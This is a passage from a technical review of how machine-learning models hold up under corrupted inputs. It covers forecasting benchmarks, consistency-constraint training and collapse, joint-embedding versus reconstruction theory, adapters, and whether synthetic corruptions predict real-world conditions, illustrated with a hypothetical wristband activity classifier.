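The severity levels also start too high to show where TimesFM's error overtakes that of GRU, a simple recurrent network. On clean data, TimesFM has an error of 0.52 and GRU has 0.68. At the mildest fault level, averaged over the four faults, TimesFM's error is already 12.3, while GRU's is 0.76. At the harshest level, TimesFM's error reaches 343 and GRU's only 0.79. The crossing lies somewhere below the mildest level tested, where a user with mild faults would most want to know which model to choose.

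GRU's curve may be flat because a recurrent network passes its inputs through functions with a limited range, so a huge false reading can change its forecast only so much. By contrast, the simplest forecaster in the test, which repeats the last value it saw, had an average squared error of about 130. This corresponds to readings displaced by about 11 units, on data whose clean errors are around 1. Ignoring such readings is right if a sensor has failed. But if the regime has changed, future values will be displaced too, and a forecaster that ignores the change will be wrong. The benchmark keeps the original future as the target, so ignoring the displaced readings improves the score in both cases.

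How robust a model appears also depends on the measure. Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.54 between clean accuracy and robustness, which they measured as the median percentage rise in error. On that measure, the forecaster that repeats the last value ranks 4th of 21, although its average error under faults is higher than that of iTransformer, which ranks last. Percentages favour models with a large clean error, so a model that ranks as robust may still produce useless forecasts. The median also falls between two harmless faults and two disastrous ones.

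### When the error falls as noise rises

A curve that improves with more corruption looks like a mistake, and sometimes it is one. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation*, tested nine forecasters on synthetic series with added noise, occasional large errors and missing values. These are the average squared errors of three of them before any change to their training:

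| Noise setting | SNR | TimesNet | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.8 dB | 0.902 | 0.542 | 0.523 |
| 0.3 | 16.6 dB | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.554 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 dB | 0.816 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 dB | 0.785 | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 dB | 0.742 | 0.552 | 0.535 |

TimesNet improves at every step, while the other two get worse before they recover. The main difference from an ordinary corruption test is that the forecasters were trained on corrupted histories to predict the clean future. If each noise setting had its own training run, the points on a curve come from different models, so the curve does not show how any one trained model responds to corruption.

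Training noise can improve a model by discouraging it from memorising details. With a squared error and weak noise, the average training error is roughly the error on the clean input plus σ²‖J‖², where J is the forecaster's Jacobian, ignoring a curvature term. Stronger noise therefore adds a larger penalty for sensitivity to the input. Some evidence suggests that at least one forecaster, Informer, needed such a penalty. Its error fell at the higher noise settings. Zhong and colleagues also developed a method that randomly switches off more of the network during training when a window looks noisy, and it reduced Informer's error by 46% on average but TimeMixer's by only 0.8%.

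Normalisation could produce the same pattern without any real improvement. If the software divides both the history and the clean future by the standard deviation of the noisy series, then at 7.4 dB the target's power shrinks to 85% of its proper value, and the squared error shrinks with it. Correcting for this would make TimesNet's curve almost flat and make PatchTST's rise by about 20%. We don't know whether this happened, but reporting the errors in the original units would rule it out.

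Noise can also help a fixed system. Suppose a converter rounds to whole steps and the true signal is 0.4 of a step. Without noise, every reading is 0. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a step is added before the converter, the readings vary but average about 0.4, so a model that averages over time can recover the signal. Adding the noise to the stored numbers would not help, because rounding has already removed the information.

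In the brain-recording study, an EEGNet model trained only on clean data showed an unexplained gain on seizures. Its balanced accuracy rose by 9.6 points with white noise at −5 dB and by 8.9 points with pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies. Clean seizures may often have fallen just short of the classifier's threshold, with the noise pushing them over it. Counting missed seizures and false alarms separately would test this. The dataset has only 14 patients, and EEGNet's clean accuracy varied between groups of them with a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so the gain may not recur with other patients. Excluding the seizure data would raise EEGNet's average loss at −5 dB from 11.9 to 15.0 points.

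### What repeats and what depends on the task

Robustness to one corruption carries over to similar corruptions but not reliably to different ones. For the six models in *Beyond Accuracy*, the ranking by loss under white noise has a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking under pink noise and −0.49 with the ranking under zeroed channels. Six models are too few to show that robustness to noise conflicts with robustness to zeroed channels, but the result gives no reason to expect a model with one to have the other. For the wristband, a good jitter curve is therefore some evidence of robustness to other additive noise and hardly any evidence of robustness to lost packets.

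Models' rankings on clean data change least when the corruption is mild or leaves the signal's structure intact, as with the first two faults that Zhao and colleagues tested. Under severe corruption, the rankings changed for both the brain-recording models and the forecasting models. The severity at which rankings change differs between studies, so it has to be measured on the intended task.

Drift alone cannot determine that threshold, because the speech study showed that more drift does not always mean more harm. A single task can also have several thresholds, because some labels require more detail than others. If the wristband's overall accuracy falls from 85% to 80% across five equally common activities, each activity may have lost 5 points, or climbing stairs alone may have lost 25. A separate accuracy curve for each activity would show which happened.

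## Training encoders to stay stable: consistency constraints and their limits

If the wristband's accuracy falls too early on a response curve, its developers can retrain the encoder. The simplest way is to add corrupted windows to the training data with their correct labels. A consistency constraint goes further and penalises any difference between the representations of two versions of one window:

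total loss = task loss + λ · d(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Here f is the encoder, x₁ and x₂ are the two versions, d is a distance and λ is a weight. With λ = 0.5, a change that cuts the distance from 0.30 to 0.15 lowers the total loss if it raises the task loss by less than 0.075.

### What to compare the corrupted window with

The formula leaves open where the second representation comes from and whether training can change it.

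| Design | The corrupted window must match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen clean target | The clean window's representation from a fixed copy of the encoder | Keeps the old encoder's faults |
| Free target | The clean window's representation from the encoder in training | Both representations can move towards a constant |
| Weak-to-strong pair | A lightly corrupted version of the same window | No clean reference |
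| Prediction-level agreement | The class probabilities predicted for the other version | Protects only the trained task |

Many methods compromise between the first two designs by using a stop-gradient. The current encoder produces the target, but each training step treats it as a constant, so the step moves the corrupted representation towards the clean one and not the reverse.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ByteAction*, combined the last two designs. Their network recognises human actions directly from the bytes of a compressed image file, which lets it work on files too damaged to open. Each training image appears in a lightly and a heavily corrupted version. The loss adds the classification errors on both to a term that compares the two sets of predicted probabilities p and q:

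½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the light version and 0.6 and 0.4 for the heavy one, the term is about 0.10.

Li and colleagues argue against training corrupted representations to match clean ones when corruption is severe, because the gap between them becomes too large to close. They require only that the prediction stay the same. This weaker constraint may not be enough for a shared encoder, because it doesn't stabilize the dimensions that the activity classifier ignores but a fall detector might need.

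### Collapse

An encoder that gives every window the same representation satisfies a free-target constraint perfectly. This failure is called collapse. The task loss counteracts it only for content that the task needs, and a large λ can outweigh the task loss even there.

For example, Chowdhury and colleagues trained networks to classify objects from sets of 3D points, with a free-target constraint on the representation. For PointNet++, raising the constraint's weight λ from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the drift under noise from 0.250 to 0.009. But its accuracy on clean objects was 82.0% at λ = 0.5 and only 47.3% at λ = 2.0, so anyone choosing λ by drift alone would have picked the worst network. Two other architectures trained normally at λ = 2.0, with clean accuracies of 90.0% and 89.3%, so a safe λ for one encoder may not be safe for another.

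Several additions to the loss or the training procedure make collapse less likely:

- A frozen target rules out a constant output, because the targets themselves differ from window to window.
- A variance term requires each output to vary across windows and the outputs to be uncorrelated with each other.
- A contrastive term pushes the representations of different windows apart.
- A slow-moving copy of the encoder can supply the target. BYOL and DINO, two widely used image methods, work this way.

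A stop-gradient helps too, but the target still changes as the shared weights change, so it offers no guarantee.

### What happens as the signal-to-noise ratio falls

A small calculation shows why the choice of target matters more under strong noise. Suppose one feature of the signal has variance 1, jitter adds noise of variance N to it, and the encoder can only multiply the feature by a number w.

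With a frozen target equal to the clean feature, the average loss is

(1 − w)² + w²N.

This is the estimation problem from the previous section, so the loss cannot go below N ÷ (1 + N), however long training lasts.

With a free target, the encoder multiplies both versions by w, and the average squared drift is w²N. Let the task loss be b(1 − w)², where b measures how much the task depends on the feature. The total is

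b(1 − w)² + λw²N,

which is smallest at w = b ÷ (b + λN). The table uses λ = 1 and b = 0.1, a feature that matters only a little to the task.

| SNR | Frozen target: best w | Frozen target: lowest loss | Free target: best w | Free target: lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 10 dB | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0 dB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| −10 dB | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.099 |

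With the free target, dropping the feature gives a loss of 0.1 at any noise level, so as the noise grows, dropping it becomes the lower-loss solution. A feature that the training task doesn't use has b = 0, and its best w is zero even under the weakest noise. The activity classifier would perform just as well without that feature, but nobody could later use it to build a fall detector.

The frozen target also shrinks the feature under strong noise, because shrinking a noisy estimate reduces its average error. But it shrinks every feature according to its noise, whether or not the labels depend on that feature. A later probe can scale a shrunken feature back up, but it can't restore one that the encoder has multiplied by zero. Unlike this encoder, real encoders can also estimate how noisy a window is from the window itself, and avoid shrinking features in clean windows.

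The calculation partly supports Li and colleagues. At −10 dB, most of a frozen-target loss is error that no training can remove. But replacing the clean target with a lightly corrupted one only reduces the penalty for discarding the missing signal and doesn't recover it. The encoder then depends on the classification losses on both versions to retain whatever the task needs.

### Leaving out the destroyed regions

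Damage often covers only part of an input, so the constraint can still apply to the rest. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* for a simulated car with a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. They add faults such as mud on the lens or a blocked lidar sector, and record a mask M for each fault. M is 0 where a pixel is untouched, 1 where it is destroyed and in between where it is partly damaged. They multiply the consistency term at each location by 1 − M and use a stop-gradient on the clean prediction.

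Suppose mud hides a pedestrian in an image. The clean prediction includes the pedestrian, but the damaged pixels contain no evidence of one. Training the network to match the clean prediction fully would teach it to make confident predictions without evidence. Tao and colleagues instead train it to report more uncertainty in such places, up to e³ (about 20) times the clean value for some outputs. Pulling a prediction towards the clean one while raising its uncertainty gives the same weights conflicting training signals, so Tao and colleagues phase in the two loss terms at different times.

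The driving system trained with the consistency term scored 38.2 on a standard driving measure when both sensors had faults, compared with 24.5 for TransFuser, an established method. The two systems differ in much more than the consistency term, so the gap doesn't show how much the masking contributed. The test faults also came from the same catalogue as the training faults, although some were more severe.

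For the wristband, the equivalent would be applying the constraint to each half-second patch before pooling, with a lower weight where data are missing. The share of missing samples is only a crude guide to that weight. A patch that has lost every other sample still shows a slow arm swing clearly, so it should get nearly full weight, while a patch in the middle of a three-second gap should get very little. Jitter damages every patch, so the weight can only be reduced for the whole window as the noise gets stronger.

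### Noise that is already in the training data

So far, the clean window has been free of noise, but real training recordings contain noise of their own. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when an encoder trained without labels will learn to ignore that noise. They compared two families of methods. Joint embedding makes the representations of two versions of an input agree, with a safeguard against collapse. Reconstruction trains an encoder and a decoder to restore the original input from a corrupted version.

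Their model is linear, which makes exact solutions possible:

1. Each training input has d independent directions. Signal occupies k of them, and the other d − k contain only Gaussian noise.
2. Training corrupts each input by adding ordinary random variation plus a fresh draw of the data's own kind of noise, multiplied by α. They call α the alignment between the corruption and the noise.
3. The encoder has k outputs, so it has to choose which k directions to keep. The ideal encoder keeps the signal and drops the noise.

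Let v be a direction's variance in the training data and a the variance that the training corruption adds to it. Joint embedding keeps the k directions with the largest

v ÷ (v + a),

which is the share of variance that two corrupted versions have in common. Reconstruction keeps those with the largest

v² ÷ (v + a),

which is the same share multiplied by v. The extra factor appears because restoring a high-variance direction removes more error from the output, even if that direction is pure noise.

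The encoder finds the signal if every noise direction ranks below every signal direction. Let γ be the variance of a noise direction and θ the ordinary variation that training adds to it. Let δ be the smallest value of v ÷ (v + a) among the signal directions, and η² the smallest value of v² ÷ (v + a). With unlimited data, the conditions are

- joint embedding: α² > (1 − δ) ÷ δ − θ ÷ γ,
- reconstruction: α² > γ ÷ η² − θ ÷ γ − 1,

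for every noise direction.

For example, if one signal direction has variance 4, training adds variance 1 to it, and θ is zero, then δ is 0.8 and η² is 3.2.

| Variance of the noise direction | α² needed for joint embedding | α² needed for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 30.25 |

Reconstruction succeeds without matching noise in training when the noise is weak, because the signal is the largest component to restore. If the noise is strong, it needs added noise with 5.5 times the standard deviation of the existing noise. Joint embedding needs added noise with only half the existing noise's standard deviation in every row, because it depends on what fraction of the variance is shared, not on how large the variance is.

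More data does not help an encoder that fails the condition. It helps in supervised learning because the network sees the same label with many different draws of noise, so any link between noise and label averages out. Without labels, the noise directions are as much a part of the data's structure as the signal. With a larger dataset, the variance estimates only become more precise, and the ranking of directions by variance stays the same.

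Under these conditions, harsh training can also hurt, because corruption that affects the signal more than the nuisance makes the nuisance look more stable. For example, if training adds variance 12 to the signal direction instead of 1, δ falls to 0.25 and joint embedding needs α² above 3.

The model's main limit is that it puts noise and signal in separate directions. White jitter on an accelerometer also affects the directions that carry the movement signal, so the wristband's encoder has to reduce noise within the directions it keeps, which this ranking doesn't address.

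### DINO, BYOL and MAE

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on images from 100 classes, with ImageNet-C corruptions adding irrelevant features of controlled strength. DINO and BYOL are joint-embedding methods, while the masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs hidden parts of an image. The table shows linear-probe accuracy at the lightest and harshest severity, and the drop as a percentage of accuracy at the lightest.

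| | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |

The results agree with the theory for strong noise. Comparing DINO with MAE is fairer than comparing BYOL with MAE, because DINO and MAE both used vision transformers while BYOL used a convolutional network. The results don't support the theory's other prediction, that reconstruction does better when noise is weak, since MAE was already last at the lightest severity. Van Assel and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs contain a lot of irrelevant background, so even the lightest setting may not count as weak noise. Reconstruction methods also usually need fine-tuning to perform at their best, which a linear probe doesn't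 provide.

Reconstruction therefore remains an option for a wristband developer. An accelerometer on a quiet wrist has little noise relative to movement, and reconstruction has the advantage in the linear model when noise is weak.

### Giving each version its own noise

When the two versions used in joint embedding come from the same noisy recording, both contain the same noise, so an encoder can improve their agreement by representing it. Suppose a direction contains only recorded noise of variance 1, and training adds independent jitter of variance 0.01 to each version. The two versions then share 99% of their variance in that direction, which makes the noise look like strong signal.

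Patil and Wang designed a method called SEANA to remove this shortcut. It estimates the clean image with an off-the-shelf denoiser, then adds a fresh draw of noise to each version. In microscopy the noise is often stronger in bright areas, so SEANA first learns a curve with 130 parameters that rescales brightness to make the noise about equally strong everywhere. It adds the fresh noise on that scale, then reverses the rescaling. SEANA learns the curve without clean images by hiding some pixels, predicting them from their neighbours and adjusting the curve to improve the predictions.

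With training on noisy CIFAR-10 images and testing on clean ones, SEANA raised accuracy by 6.4 to 20.5 points across six noise settings and three training methods. It also made the representations more stable, reducing the noise share from 0.021 to 0.013 at the milder Gaussian noise level and from 0.115 to 0.063 at the stronger one.

Patil and Wang then used 32,266 real images of single cells, labelled with seven stages of the cell cycle. They removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

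| Probe accuracy | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| Denoising, no fresh noise | 47.3% | 59.6% |
| Fresh noise, no brightness curve | 74.2% | 46.5% |
| Full SEANA | 75.5% | 75.7% |

For SimCLR, a contrastive method, nearly all the gain came from the fresh noise, and denoising alone barely helped. Without the brightness curve, BYOL's representations collapsed towards a single line. Mismatched noise can therefore be worse than no noise, at least for a method without an explicit term that keeps representations apart.

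SEANA assumes that noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and it depends on a denoiser that may fail when the SNR is very low. The independence assumption would hold for the electronic noise in an accelerometer, but that noise is too weak to matter much. It would fail for vibration from a loose strap, where neighbouring samples are correlated.

### Gains on matching corruptions in ten point-cloud networks

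The study by Chowdhury and colleagues is the most thorough test of a consistency constraint here, because it covers ten architectures and separates the constraint from the corrupted data. They retrained every network with three altered copies of each object: one randomly rotated, one with Gaussian noise added to its points, and one without the points that a camera on one side could not see. The loss was

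task loss + 0.5 × the sum of the three cosine distances from the clean object's representation.

They then tested on ModelNet40-C, an independent benchmark with 15 corruptions at five severities. As a control, they trained the same ten networks on the same kinds of altered copies, in the same proportions, without the consistency term. The table shows changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, for eight of the 15 corruptions.

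| Test corruption | Resembles a training copy | Accuracy before | Change, copies only | Change, copies and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar scan | Yes | 36.4% | +17.0 | +13.4 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 43.4% | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Cutout | Yes | 88.1% | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Rotation | Yes | 82.0% | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Added background points | No | 29.9% | −1.9 | −1.4 |
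| Impulse noise | No | 69.6% | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Shear | No | 79.4% | −5.6 | −1.1 |

Gains were large only when the corruption resembled a training copy and the baseline had room to improve. Added background points left the most room, but no training copy resembled them and accuracy didn't rise. Cutout resembles occlusion, but the networks already handled it. Impulse noise is a partial exception, perhaps because it displaces points as Gaussian noise does.

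The altered copies produced the two large gains, which were slightly larger in the control, where the constraint was omitted. The constraint limited the harm elsewhere. Training on the copies alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points on rotation, shear and three other distortions, while adding the constraint kept those losses to 1.3 points or less. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, accuracy was 72.1% before retraining, 72.1% with the copies alone and 74.0% with the constraint.

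The constraint's effect varied widely between the networks in these averages. PointNet reached 76.6% on corrupted objects with the constraint and 69.0% without it, but PointNet++ did better without it, at 84.6% against 80.1% with it. The control had only one training run per network, so some gaps of this size might not recur in repeat runs.

One network, RISurConv, lost clean accuracy under both kinds of training, falling from 89.2% to 75.3% with the constraint and to 73.2% with the copies alone, which suggests that the copies caused the drop. In an earlier set of runs, raising λ gradually from 0 to 0.5 over the first ten passes through the data restored its accuracy to 90.4%. The same gradual start improved the overall corruption score for five of the eight networks tried and worsened it for three, so it makes more sense as a fix for a failed run than as a default.

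The number of errors left to remove also didn't predict how much the constraint helped. The networks made the most errors at the harshest severity, but the gain stayed between 9 and 11 points for occlusion and between 11 and 15 for lidar at every severity level.

To check that the benefit lay in the representations, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with three simple rules that need no training. Accuracy under occlusion rose with all three rules for nine of the ten networks. The gains were much smaller when the test used Euclidean distances on unnormalised representations. A cosine constraint does not restrict a vector's length, so developers should choose a distance that suits the classifiers they plan to use.

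### Adding stability to a finished encoder

The wristband's maker may already have several products that depend on the existing 128 numbers. Retraining the encoder would change those numbers for clean windows too, and every classifier would need refitting. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, avoid this by freezing the encoder F and training a small network E, called an adapter, on its output. For a clean input x and a corrupted version x′, the loss averages two kinds of term:

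‖E(F(x)) − F(x)‖² and ‖E(F(x′)) − F(x)‖².

The first loss term keeps clean representations at their original positions, and the second moves corrupted representations back to those positions. Both targets are frozen, so the encoder can't minimize the loss by producing a constant output.

On a set of photographs in ten classes, with DINO as the frozen encoder, the adapter raised accuracy from 71% to 94% on rotated images and from 58% to as much as 86% on noisy ones. Distances between clean images stayed almost the same. Eikenberry and colleagues also trained adapters with two other losses, including the contrastive loss of SimCLR, but these gave lower accuracy and badly distorted the original distances. A contrastive loss groups similar inputs and spreads the others apart, which is useful when training from scratch. In a finished product, rearranging the representations this way would disrupt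 any nearest-neighbour search or existing classifier that relies on their original positions.

An adapter can't restore information that the encoder has lost. Eikenberry and colleagues suggest a quick check, the collision rate, which is the share of corrupted inputs whose nearest clean neighbour belongs to a different class. If 40% of the wristband's noisy walking windows are closest to clean sitting windows, an adapter has little chance of separating the two activities, and the developers will probably have to retrain the encoder.

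### Testing beyond the training severity

A frozen target can also guide the retraining of a whole encoder. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) started with two identical copies of DINO, a teacher and a student. The teacher stayed frozen and received clean images. Through a process called distillation, the researchers trained the student on distorted images to match the teacher's overall vector, patch vectors and attention weights. They then fine-tuned the student on labelled images with the same distortion and compared it with a copy of DINO that had only been fine-tuned.

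| Distortion | Fine-tuning only | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels masked | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| 90% of pixels masked | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Milder blur | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Stronger blur | 80.1% | 83.9% |

The gains range from 1.3 to 3.9 points and are larger at the harsher setting of each distortion. Both networks trained on distorted images, so this comparison tests the constraint more directly than a comparison with a network trained only on clean data would. But the student made 25 extra passes through the images, which may explain part of the gain. Matching the overall vector alone gave 81.2%, 84.1% and 83.6% at the three harsher settings, within a point of the full method, so the extra targets added little.

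The benefit was often much greater on new datasets. On tissue images from several hospitals, with 90% of pixels masked, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 76.0%.

Alexis and colleagues also tested both networks on distortions stronger than any in training. Accuracy fell for both, but the distilled network stayed ahead. *ByteAction* offers figures for a similar test. In training, the expected share of damaged bytes reached at most 25%, while three of the four test levels were above that. These are accuracies on Stanford40, a set of photographs showing 40 actions:

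| Damaged bytes | ByteFormer | ByteAction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| 12% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| 30% | 25.6% | 50.6% |
| 42% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| 56% | 5.9% | 26.8% |

The advantage extends well beyond the training range, and clean accuracy didn't drop. But ByteFormer, the starting network, wasn't trained on damaged files, so the table combines the effect of training on damaged files with the effect of the consistency term. The point-cloud control suggests that training on damaged files could account for most of the advantage.

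Both studies increased the severity of familiar kinds of damage, which is easier to handle than a new kind. Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each distortion and acknowledge this as a limitation. A wristband built the same way would need software to decide whether a window was noisy or incomplete before choosing an encoder, and neither encoder would suit a window with both problems.

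### Choosing the training severities

Training should concentrate on perturbation levels where accuracy is poor but the input still contains the needed information. In the invented wristband report, gain errors did not reduce accuracy and masking 10% of samples lowered it by less than a point, so training on either would barely help. Training on masking of 30% to 60% and jitter of 0.063 to 0.2 g could help more.

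Developers can find the upper end of the severity range by training a separate network on severely damaged windows. If it still scores close to the floor, either the damage has removed the signal or the network has failed to learn it, and there is little reason to push the encoder's representations together at that level. Developers could leave such windows out or reduce λ for them. Drawing severities from a continuous range also makes the encoder less likely to adapt to three particular settings, and reserving the harshest tier for the test would show whether the benefit extends beyond the severities used in training.

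The mixture of severities matters as well as the range. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, show that weak Gaussian noise changes the average training loss to about

clean loss + (σ² ÷ 2) × curvature,

where the curvature is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the inputs. The penalty grows with noise power. If a third of the wristband's noisy windows came from each jitter tier, at relative powers of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the severe tier would supply 90% of the penalty. The formula is unreliable for noise that strong, but the imbalance is a good reason to use more light and moderate windows than severe ones.

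Wiemann and colleagues also found that the timing of the noise matters. They added noise to every image during one training pass in five, used clean images for the rest, and limited the size of the updates made on noisy images. This improved accuracy on clean, corrupted and stylistically altered images with almost no extra computation. Impulse noise worked better for convolutional networks and Gaussian noise for transformers. Their method has no consistency term, so it is a useful comparison for any constraint that needs two or more versions of every input.

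### Which controls to run

A comparison between the original encoder and the retrained one mixes several changes. Three further sets of training runs would separate them:

| Training run | What it separates out |
|---|---|
| Clean windows only, for the same number of updates | The effect of longer training |
| The same corrupted windows with λ = 0 | The effect of the corrupted data |
| Several values of λ, including one that is clearly too high | The trade between stability and lost content |

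The second run is the most worth doing, since it changed the explanation of the point-cloud gains. It should include as many corrupted windows as the constrained run, because a constraint that uses three corrupted copies of each input exposes the network to far more corrupted data than ordinary augmentation does.

The developers should run each setting with at least three random seeds, since the best network in the point-cloud study varied with the seed. If the encoder uses batch normalisation, they should also decide which windows to compute its stored statistics from. Tao and colleagues froze theirs once training began to mix clean and damaged inputs, because statistics averaged over the mixture would not have matched either type of input.

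The results should include accuracy on clean data for each activity and performance on a task that was not used in training. For the wristband, the developers could fit a fall-detection probe on clean windows before and after retraining. If activity recognition under jitter improves while fall detection on clean windows gets worse, the constraint has probably removed information that was useful for detecting falls but not needed to predict the activity labels.

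## What the test results say about a deployed system

To estimate how often the wristband will be wrong on customers' wrists, its maker needs the response curves, evidence that artificial damage affects models much as real damage does, and an estimate of how often each kind of damage occurs.

### Early comparisons with natural data

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used artificial damage such as noise and blur. Others used unmodified photographs from new sources such as ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.

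Classifiers that are more accurate on the usual photographs also tend to do better on new ones. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 models with ordinary training. The curve predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the usual ones, and a model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on usual photographs).

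In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose ordinary models with those starting accuracies reach 70% and 79% on the new photographs. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −3, although the second is slightly more accurate on the new photographs.

Among the models without ordinary training, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial perturbations, it was −0.05.

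This is weaker evidence against corruption tests than it looks. ImageNetV2 tests a distribution shift to a new set of photographs, which are not especially noisy or blurred. There was also little effective robustness to predict, because accuracy on the usual photographs explained almost all the differences between ordinary models, and even the best of the more accurate models scored only about 2 points above what that accuracy predicted. The result shows that robustness to artificial noise doesn't prepare a model for a new set of photographs, but not whether artificial noise predicts the effect of real noise.

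Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which selection of corruptions best predicts robustness to natural shifts. They used their overlap score to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, then drew 1,000 random selections for each of several designs. Across 21 models, they correlated the accuracy lost under each selection with the accuracy lost on five natural datasets.

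| Selection of corruptions | Mean correlation with natural datasets |
|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 0.668 |
| Two from each of three categories | 0.694 |
| One from each of six categories | 0.716 |
| Three from each of six categories | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-P (sequences of slightly altered pictures) | 0.650 |

The top three rows all use six corruptions, so the improvement among them comes from variety. ImageNet-C was still the better predictor for ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.857, compared with 0.785 for the largest balanced selections.

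That 0.857 is far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same dataset, probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy. They report that the models' clean accuracies were comparable, but the models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on far more images, and such networks usually differ by more than ten points on ImageNet. If more accurate models lose less on both kinds of test, the losses will correlate even when neither adds information beyond clean accuracy. The correlation could still help someone choose between finished models, but a clean test might have given much the same ranking with less work.

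### Agreement on average, disagreement by condition

Later studies matched particular corruptions with the conditions they imitate. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a road scene. They trained the models on clear-weather photographs, then compared their scores on artificially corrupted photographs with those on real photographs taken in rain, snow, fog and darkness. All the artificial corruptions came from ImageNet-C at severity level 3.

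| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A straight-line prediction would explain 75% of the variation between models for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night, based on the squared correlations. The low figure for night is expected, because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so choosing a corruption because its name matches the real condition is unreliable.

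Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. That conclusion seems too strong, given that two of the specific matches are so weak. The scores are also raw accuracies, so part of the 0.759 presumably reflects some models being better on everything.

Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, asked whether artificial damage leads an engineer to choose the right system. They compared programs that work out a camera's path from its video, including two that use learned networks, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. On one driving route, DPVO had the smaller position error in 30 of 43 comparisons under simple image corruptions. DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons under corruptions that accounted for the scene's depth, and in 14 of 15 under compound corruptions.

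They then compared the compound corruptions with real drives. Each figure is DPVO's error minus DROID-SLAM's, in metres, so a negative value favours DPVO.

| Artificial condition | Difference | Real condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | 17.96 | Rainy afternoon | 16.40 |
| Fog and contrast | 2.27 | Winter morning | 5.15 |
| Brightness and contrast | 5.51 | Cloudy evening | −10.85 |

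Two of the three choices also held in the real conditions, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. Each real condition is a single drive on a different route. Even without corruption, the better of the two learned systems changed from route to route, so the evening reversal may have had little to do with the light. The contrast between the simple and the depth-aware corruptions is more convincing. Both were applied to the same route, so the choice of corruption alone changed which system looked better.

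In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a reversal in models that answer questions about driving videos. The table gives accuracy averaged over three levels of question difficulty.

| | Gemma 4-31B, artificial | Cosmos-Reason2-32B, artificial | Gemma's lead | Gemma 4-31B, real | Cosmos-Reason2-32B, real | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8% | 65.2% | 5.6 | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7.4 |
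| Snow | 68.8% | 65.4% | 3.4 | 72.5% | 77.7% | −5.2 |
| Night | 74.7% | 67.9% | 6.9 | 73.2% | 80.2% | −7.0 |
| Fog | 73.1% | 66.1% | 7.0 | 82.0% | 87.3% | −5.3 |

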